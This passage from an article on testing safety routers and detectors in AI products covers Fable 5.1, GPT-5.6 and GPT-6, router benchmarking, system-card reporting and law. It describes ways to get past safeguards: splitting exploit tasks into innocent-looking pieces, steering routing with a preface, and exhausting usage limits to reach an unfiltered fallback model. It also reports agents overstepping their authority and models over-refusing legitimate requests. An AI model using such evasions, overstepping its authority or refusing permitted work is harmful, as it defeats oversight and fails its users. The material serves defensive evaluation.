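That conclusion holds for requests like those in the tests, where the aim is stated openly. If the detector misses a request, the user gets the full capability of the underlying model. With the safeguards off, that model built working exploits for the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 attempts. Opus 5, which Anthropic describes as an improvement on Opus 4.8 across the board, did so in 131.

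The best evidence about missed requests comes from Trajectory Labs, an outside firm that spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1. It never obtained a complete exploit from Fable alone. But in ten sessions, its testers split a forbidden task into pieces that looked defensive or educational, and Fable helped with those. Four of the sessions ended with a working exploit after a less capable model supplied the missing parts. This is the combination attack that Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt described, carried out against a current product. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have produced comparable results unaided. If so, Fable added little, but checking this requires a control in which the same testers spend the same hours on the same tasks with only the less capable model.

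Anthropic also tested the complete arrangement with switching turned on, which few developers have reported doing. An AI investigator ran about 720 simulated scenarios and scored the product's behaviour. Switching caused "minor regressions on several dimensions", because the conversation continued with a model somewhat more willing to misbehave. Anthropic points out that this model is also less able to cause serious harm. A model can be both, which is another reason to score willingness and capability separately.

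### What honest users lose

One drawback of having a detector send requests to a weaker model is a loss of quality. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* gives results from Agents' Last Exam, which tests AI agents on practical tasks.

| Who did the task | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Fable 5, on tasks it answered itself | 22.8% |
| Opus 4.8, on tasks diverted from Fable 5 | 17.6% |
| Fable 5 as users receive it, on all tasks | 22.0% |
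| Opus 4.8, on all tasks | 15.8% |

If the overall score is a simple average, the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks, far more than the 5% of ordinary sessions. The difference between 22.8% and 17.6% isn't an exact measure of the loss, because the diverted tasks may have been easier or harder than the rest. To measure the loss exactly, a tester would have to run the diverted tasks on Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards.

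*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the launch, defends the arrangement on the grounds that the alternative for users was "getting put back into Opus 100% of the time". By the figures above, a user who was sometimes switched still did better than one who had only Opus. This is a fair argument about usefulness. It assumes that Anthropic would not have released Fable without the safeguards, which is what the company said.

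### Comparing a safety router with a single model

In the worked example, sending every request to the careful model would be safer than routing, because the careful model fails on 1% of sensitive requests while the product with the router fails on at least 3.1%. The router is worthwhile only if the careful model is too slow, too expensive or too likely to refuse harmless requests.

In practice, nobody may know in advance which model is safest. Bhatti and Vaddina studied how this uncertainty affects tests of safety routers. Their routers were more general than the ones in ChatGPT and Claude. For each request, the router predicted how likely each model was to give a harmful answer and chose the model with the lowest predicted risk.

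Researchers usually compare such a router with the best single model in the pool. Some identify that model from the test results. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of requests in the long run, and a tester tries both on the same 100 requests. By luck, one might fail on 8 and the other on 12. If the tester always picks the model that did better, the measured failure rate of the "best model" will average about 8.3% when the models' failures are independent, even though both models have a long-run rate of 10%. The router doesn't have this advantage, because it has to choose a model before anyone sees the answers.

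Shihab and colleagues had identified this flaw in August 2026. According to Bhatti and Vaddina, Shihab's group proved that when accuracy is measured on randomly divided questions, choosing the best model on the test data always tilts the comparison in that model's favour. Bhatti and Vaddina measured the size of the effect for harmful answers, including kinds of harm that neither the router nor the person choosing the single model had seen.

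The experiment used the 44 models and 393 harmful requests described earlier. The router was tuned on some categories of harm and tested on others. A single model was also chosen in two ways, once using the test results and once using only the tuning categories. The table gives the average rate of harmful answers for pools of different sizes.

| Models in the pool | Single model picked in hindsight | Router | Single model picked fairly |
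|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 22.3% | 23.0% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 18.1% | 19.5% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 13.9% | 16.2% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 8.2% | 11.3% |

With two models, the same router looked 3.6 percentage points worse than the model picked in hindsight and 0.7 points better than the one picked fairly. With all 44 models, no router could have beaten the model picked in hindsight, because in every round of testing at least one model had a perfect score.

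The results were very different when they divided the requests at random, so that tuning and testing covered the same categories. With two models, picking in hindsight gained only 0.3 points, and the router beat even the hindsight choice by 2.4 points. The router could learn, for example, that one model was weak on copyright, and apply that to new copyright requests. When a category was new, much less of what the router had learned applied. Its predictions could tell a request that a model would answer harmfully from one that it wouldn't about 86% of the time with familiar categories and 65% with unfamiliar ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

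A company that tests its safety router on a random sample of past requests could therefore get an excellent result that would not hold for a new kind of misuse.

Even the router's small advantage in the fair comparison owed little to routing. In 91% of the tests with two models, it sent every unfamiliar request to the model a fair tester would have picked anyway. Tuning had made it discount its own predictions and use a single model. Almost all of its average gain came from occasionally using a better model, so a company could have got nearly the same benefit by choosing one model more carefully.

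Bhatti and Vaddina also looked at AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the material that an AI agent reads. A router that always chose the best model for each task before it began would have reduced harm by at most two percentage points, because one model already failed very rarely. This shows that routing adds little when one model dominates. It does not show how routing would perform when several models have different weaknesses, and they found no suitable benchmark for testing this.

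### How far these results apply

The large effect comes mainly from one dataset. Bhatti and Vaddina tested seven datasets, and only three met the criterion they had set in advance. In the main dataset, 100 of the 393 requests were about copyright. Without those requests, the extra advantage of picking in hindsight on unfamiliar categories fell from 4.1 points to 1.1.

The advantage of picking the model in hindsight also depended on the judge. The study counted an answer as harmful if either of two AI judges did. With all 44 models, the advantage was 11.3 points by that definition but only 1.2 by the GPT judge alone. With two models, it varied less, from 2.9 points by the GPT judge to 4.3 by the Llama judge. The requests were in English and mostly single messages, so the study can't show how a router would handle a long conversation with someone in distress.

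The study also doesn't show that the safeguards in ChatGPT or Claude fail. Those products use a detector for a few known kinds of risk and send flagged requests to a fixed destination, rather than using a router to find the safest of 44 models. Anthropic aims for Fable to be no more dangerous than Opus on flagged subjects and more useful on everything else, so it should be compared with a product that uses Opus throughout. The warning about unfamiliar categories still applies, because a detector trained on current attacks may miss new ones.

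Another experiment supports testing the whole product instead of just the detector. Bhatti and Vaddina used logs of agents that had met hidden malicious instructions to calculate what would have happened if a second model had taken over whenever the first failed to mention them. An attacker who chose the right wording could reduce how often GPT-5.4 mentioned the instructions from 22.6% to 3.0%. Yet estimated harm fell by 5 to 11 points, because more tasks went to a second model and one of the candidates, Claude Sonnet 4.6, resisted most of the attacks. Without that candidate, estimated harm rose by 2 to 9 points, even though the detector's results were the same. These figures are calculated from old runs, and a live test might give different ones.

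### What a fair test needs

A fair test uses whole categories of harm that the detector or router wasn't tuned on. The assessor might tune it on fraud, harassment and drugs, test it on self-harm and weapons, and then repeat with other categories held back. The assessor can also report results on a random split, which show how the product would do if future requests resembled past ones. If a commercial product's training data is secret, outsiders can't be sure that any category is new to the detector, but they can write requests about recent events or newly discovered techniques, or ask the developer which categories it used.

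The assessor also must choose the single model for comparison before seeing the test results, using the same data the developer used to tune the router. If a report includes the score of the model that turned out best in hindsight, it should label that score as a limit that nobody could have been sure of reaching. The assessor should test the router and the single model on the same requests and use the same judge for both, so that the results can be compared request by request.

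The test should also include harmless requests. In the study by Bhatti and Vaddina, the model with the fewest harmful answers refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the typical model. A router that sent everything to that model would do very well on harm but refuse too many harmless requests. Some of the harmless requests in the test should be difficult, such as a nurse's question about overdoses or a programmer's request to fix a security flaw.

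Harmless test requests also have to go through the detector. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 refused only 0.34% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects in its consumer app, but it ran that test without the detectors that cause switching. The 0.34% therefore doesn't include mistaken switches, such as a harmless toxicology question sent to Opus 5. The assessor should count refusals and mistaken switches separately, then have both models answer the mistakenly switched requests to measure how much worse the replies became.

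## Reporting the result and deciding when to test again

Since GPT-5, OpenAI has continued to report safety results one model at a time, though it groups the models into system cards in different ways. The *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.2 Thinking together. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published three months later, covers only the reasoning model and leaves out the Pro version. OpenAI returned to a joint card in July 2026 with the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers the flagship Sol, the cheaper Terra, and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI adapted the safeguards to each model's capabilities, so readers can't assume that all three have the same protection.

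A model's name may not identify its version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update card from August, gives results for new versions of Sol and Luna in ordinary chats. ChatGPT Work and OpenAI's coding product Codex kept the July versions, so "GPT-5.6 Sol" meant different models in different parts of ChatGPT. OpenAI distinguishes the versions by month, and an assessor's report should do the same.

The August card lets readers directly compare Luna, the default model for free users, with Sol, the default for paying users. The table gives failure rates calculated from OpenAI's scores on difficult conversations.

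| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 8.6% | 2.6% |
| Gore | 23.5% | 13.5% |
| Extremism | 9.4% | 7.5% |
| Self-harm | 6.6% | 6.8% |
| Violent crime | 4.1% | 4.3% |

The smaller model did about as well as the larger one or better. But OpenAI ran these tests without the product's other safeguards, which include an extra filter for graphic sexual content. Some of the tests were probably also small. All six extremism scores in OpenAI's table, including those for older models, match what a test of 53 prompts, with one answer each, would produce. If the test was that size, Sol and Luna differ by a single answer, and Sol's true failure rate could be anywhere from 4% to 20%.

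OpenAI's simulated tests and live trials also gave conflicting results. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of Sol's messages followed the safety policy, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced. But in live trials, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses on this subject. The simulated users may have been much more persistent than real ones, or the live trials may have been too small to reveal a rare problem. An assessor whose results conflict like this should report both.

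### Turning a model's traffic estimate into a product figure

In the GPT-5.4 Thinking card, OpenAI estimated how often the model would break its rules in ordinary use. It applied the simulation method described earlier to anonymised conversations typical of GPT-5.2 Thinking's recent traffic, and estimated that 466 of every million outputs from the new model would violate the harassment policy (99.9534% would not).

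The four decimal places suggest more precision than the method has. In OpenAI's earlier research on this method, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. An error of that size would put the true figure at about 310 or 700 per million.

OpenAI says the estimate is for the model alone, and expects fewer violations in production because other safeguards block some of them. To get a figure for ChatGPT, an assessor would take the weighted average from earlier, using ordinary traffic, and add the fraction $b_i$ of each model's violations that the other safeguards block:

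$$
F = \sum_i s_i f_i (1-b_i)
$$

Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking answered 10% of messages, and a fast model answered the rest and violated the policy 0.2% of the time. If the safeguards blocked half of all violations, users would see about 920 violations per million answers, twice the published rate for Thinking. These inputs are invented, but the example shows why OpenAI's expectation of a lower rate in production applies only to messages that Thinking answers.

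OpenAI could calculate the real figure by repeating the exercise on each model's traffic and passing the new replies through its filters. It would have to do this again after a routing change, because the change would alter which conversations reach the reasoning model. OpenAI used the estimate mainly to check that the new model was not much worse than the old one, and a model-level figure is good enough for that.

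### The GPT-6 cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported results for the flagship on 3 September, and an appendix added on 22 September covers GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All three models received the same jailbreak prompts, again without the production safeguards. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Type of request | Astra | Sol | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 2.7% | 14.2% | 26.2% |
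| Biology, severe | 1.8% | 18.7% | 27.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 5.3% | 10.5% | 23.0% |
| Violence, severe | 1.7% | 9.5% | 10.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 8.5% | 20.2% | 12.5% |

These results include 95% confidence intervals, which the original GPT-5 card lacked for its jailbreak test, but not the share of requests routed to each model. From October, paying users got Sol at every ChatGPT setting except Pro, so someone who read only Astra's results would expect about a tenth as many successful attacks in the severe biology category as Sol allowed. Luna did better than Sol on cybersecurity, but OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may come from refusing more requests in general, including legitimate ones.

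Even Sol's figures may be out of date for ordinary chats. OpenAI published a separate card for an October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), on the day Sol reached those settings.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) gives the new versions of Astra and Sol different risk ratings. According to the passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, but only Astra reaches "High" for the ability to improve AI systems. GPT-6 Sol had been below Critical for cybersecurity. So when OpenAI began bringing GPT-6.2 Sol to ordinary chats in late November, the model behind "Instant" moved up a risk level, but users still saw the same label.

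SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why a report must also state which safeguards were on. It compares versions with the same underlying model but different safeguards. One test asked for help evading screening, presumably the checks that suppliers make on orders of genetic material. Every version refused when the production safeguards were on, but an early version rarely refused when the separate biology classifiers were off. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

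A tester had to see both versions to learn that the production version's perfect score depended almost entirely on the classifiers. Results from the version without them would, on their own, have greatly overstated what users could get.

Businesses that buy a router from another company depend on its documentation to know what they are testing. According to Microsoft's 2025 documentation for its Foundry router, one content filter covers everything passing through the router, and each router version has a fixed set of models. A customer who accepts automatic updates may therefore get a different set of models without choosing it. Amazon described its Bedrock prompt routing as optimised for English, so a customer with users in other languages would need to measure the share of requests sent to each model separately for those users.

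### Whether the law applies to the model or the product

The main European and Californian laws on advanced AI apply most of their safety-testing requirements to models. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes a general-purpose AI model from an AI system, the finished product that people use. Under Article 53, a company that offers such a model must document it, give information to the businesses that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires evaluation, adversarial testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than $10^{25}$ operations.

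California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Suppose a company above that revenue threshold trains one large model with $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations and two small ones with $2 \times 10^{24}$ each, and puts a router in front of them.

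| | Large model | Each small model | Routed product |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Documentation, evaluation, adversarial testing, incident reporting | Documentation; more if the European Commission designates it as a systemic risk | Users must know they are dealing with AI; further duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, once those rules apply |
| SB 53 | Public report at release, with a summary of the catastrophic-risk assessment | No release report | No separate safety test |

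A small model made by cutting down the large one might also be a frontier model under SB 53, because the law counts the computing power used for later modifications together with that used for the original training.

Neither law requires the company to publish the share of requests each model answers. The company could therefore comply by testing the large model thoroughly, even if the small ones answer most requests. Focusing on the large model makes some sense for catastrophic risks, which depend on capability, but it leaves out everyday harms such as poor advice to someone in distress.

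The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes somewhat further. Its safety chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk, but companies that sign it accept that they should consider the software around a model when they assess its risks. They also agree to update their report to the EU's AI Office if the model's capabilities, or the way products use it, change materially. Removing a filter from the large model might count as a material change, but raising a threshold so that more people get a small model probably would not.

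### A report on an invented product

An assessor can report the essential results for a routed product in one table. This example is for Quill, an invented writing assistant with three models. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| What was tested | Quill, free plan, default settings, 1–5 March; one try per request; unsafe answers counted after any filtering |
| Models and versions | Large 3.1, Small 3.1, and Mini 2.0 as the fallback after 40 messages a day |
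| Shares of ordinary requests | Large 20%, Small 78%, Mini 2% (10,000 logged requests) |
| Shares of harmful requests, before the limit | Large 30%, Small 70% (2,000 prompts) |
| Failure rate of Large | 6 of 600, or 1.0% (0.5% to 2.2%) |
| Failure rate of Small | 84 of 1,400, or 6.0% (4.9% to 7.4%) |
| Failure rate of Mini, tested separately | 60 of 500, or 12.0% (9.4% to 15.1%) |
| Product's failure rate, before the limit | 90 of 2,000, or 4.5% (3.7% to 5.5%) |
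| Safeguards | An output filter on Large and Small, none on Mini |
| Steering test | A short preface raised Small's share from 70% to 88%; 27 of 500 answers were unsafe, or 5.4% (3.7% to 7.7%) |
| Not tested | Steering towards Large, usefulness of unsafe answers, long conversations, other languages, outages |

The summary at the top of the report should give two figures: 4.5% for a user within the daily limit and 12% for a user who has passed it. Combining them would require knowing what share of harmful requests arrive after the limit. The 2% in the table can't be used for this because it comes from ordinary traffic, and someone determined to misuse Quill would probably send more messages than most users.

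The steering test clearly changed the routing, but it doesn't show that the product became less safe. The 5.4% is exactly what you get by combining the two models' rates in their new shares, but its range includes the original 4.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise that small, the assessor would need about 9,000 prompts with the preface and another 9,000 without it. Sending the same prompts both ways could reduce that number.

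The ranges account only for chance in the choice of prompts, not for grading mistakes, so the report should also state who or what graded the answers and how often a second grader agreed. The missing filter on Mini is the most useful finding for Quill's developers, who could add the filter without changing the router.

### What to leave out of the public version

Keeping each model's failure rate secret would mostly disadvantage honest readers. Publishing the rates would help attackers choose which model to target. In Quill's case, they would learn to use up the daily allowance and then ask Mini. But attackers could find this out for themselves with little effort, because fifty harmful requests to each model would produce about six unsafe answers from Mini and probably none or one from Large. A customer choosing an assistant for a school is much less likely to run that experiment.

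The public report can leave out details that would save an attacker real work. For example, it can mention that a short preface changed the routing without printing the preface, and it can omit the router's exact threshold. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI similarly publishes a summary of its safeguards report but withholds details that could help attackers. It showed its detailed biological threat scenarios only to selected outside experts. SB 53 also lets companies redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they have to describe what kind of material they removed and why.

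The assessor can delay publishing a weakness that the company can fix quickly. SecureBio reported the missing refusals to OpenAI before GPT-6.2 Astra's release and published the finding on 2 December, after OpenAI supplied the updated version. For Quill, the assessor might give the company a few weeks to add the filter to Mini before publishing both the original result and the retest. An open-ended delay would be hard to justify, because users would be relying on a safety report that omitted its worst result.

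### When a result expires

After a change to a routed product, the assessor usually has to repeat only some of the tests.

| Change | Tests to run again | Results that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Router retrained | Routing shares, product's failure rate, steering | Each model's failure rate on the full set of prompts; capability tests |
| Threshold changed | The same | The same |
| Model added or updated | All tests of that model and its filters; switches to and from it; routing shares; product's failure rate; steering | Tests of the other models alone |
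| Model removed | Routing shares, product's failure rate, steering | Tests of the remaining models alone |
| Usage limits changed | Share of requests that reach the fallback; failure rate for heavy users | Each model's failure rate; routing before the limit |
| Filter changed | Failure rates and false alarms with the filter on | Tests of the models without safeguards |

A model's failure rate on the requests it received can't be reused after the routing changes. Suppose Quill's owner raises the threshold to save money, and Small's share of harmful requests goes from 70% to 85%. Applying the old rates gives a product failure rate of about 5.3%. But Large used to answer the newly moved requests, and Small might fail on more than 6% of them.

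The assessor can avoid most of this problem by having every model answer every prompt in the original test and saving the router's scores. After a threshold change, the assessor can work out which model would answer each prompt and count the stored answers without running any model again. After retraining, only the router has to process the prompts again. The assessor has to redo steering tests in either case, because an attacker would adapt to the new router or threshold.

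OpenAI's release notes from 2026 include several of these changes. In February, OpenAI's *Model release notes* announced new behaviour for GPT-5.2 Instant, which kept its name. Three days later, they announced the retirement of GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. In August, OpenAI gave free users unlimited text chats and a new default model, which made earlier estimates of how often they reached a text limit obsolete. In September, OpenAI stopped switching Plus and Pro users to a mini model when they reached their limit in ChatGPT Voice. The mini model's test results were still valid, but they no longer described what happened to those users at the limit.

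Changes to defaults matter too. In October, OpenAI warned that some Plus and Pro users of ChatGPT Work might see GPT-6.1 Terra at medium effort in the default presets instead of GPT-6.1 Sol at light effort. Many people never change a default, so this could move a large share of requests from Sol to Terra, even though both models were already available.

Filters also need testing again when the model behind them changes. One of the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra detects harmful content from patterns in the model's internal activity before the content reaches the user. OpenAI trains and tunes this kind of detector separately for each model because the patterns differ, so a catch rate measured with one model is weak evidence of how well the filter will work with the next.

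Developers can reuse some of a model's test results when they build a new product on it. When OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, it relied on Astra's existing ratings for biological and cyber capability. It ran new tests on what was different, including how the agents handled incoming email and long series of tasks. In 100 simulated runs, each with 500 emails including 166 attacks, no attack succeeded. But the task tests showed a problem that OpenAI could not have predicted from Astra's original results. When it raised the number of tasks between the first and the last from five to ten, the share of runs in which agents were flagged for overstepping their authority rose from 8.6% to 19.7%.

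OpenAI uses a similar shortcut between models. It did not run its most advanced biology tests on GPT-6 Luna because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the easier ones. This is reasonable when one model is clearly weaker at the capability being tested. It would be risky for refusals, since GPT-6 Luna resisted cyber jailbreaks better than GPT-6 Sol but resisted biological jailbreaks less well.

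Jailbreak results can become outdated even if the product stays the same, because attackers improve. In the September tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, then about two months old, resisted only 10.3% of the severe biology attacks. That figure exaggerates the decline, because OpenAI's attacking models had written the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. Still, an assessor should rerun jailbreak and steering tests with new attacks, both on a fixed schedule and after each change to the product.

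A company might not announce that it has retrained a router or changed a threshold. An assessor with access to the logs can check for such changes by sending the same few hundred prompts every month. With about 300 prompts per round, the assessor would detect a shift in one model's share of the prompts from 70% to 80% about four times in five.
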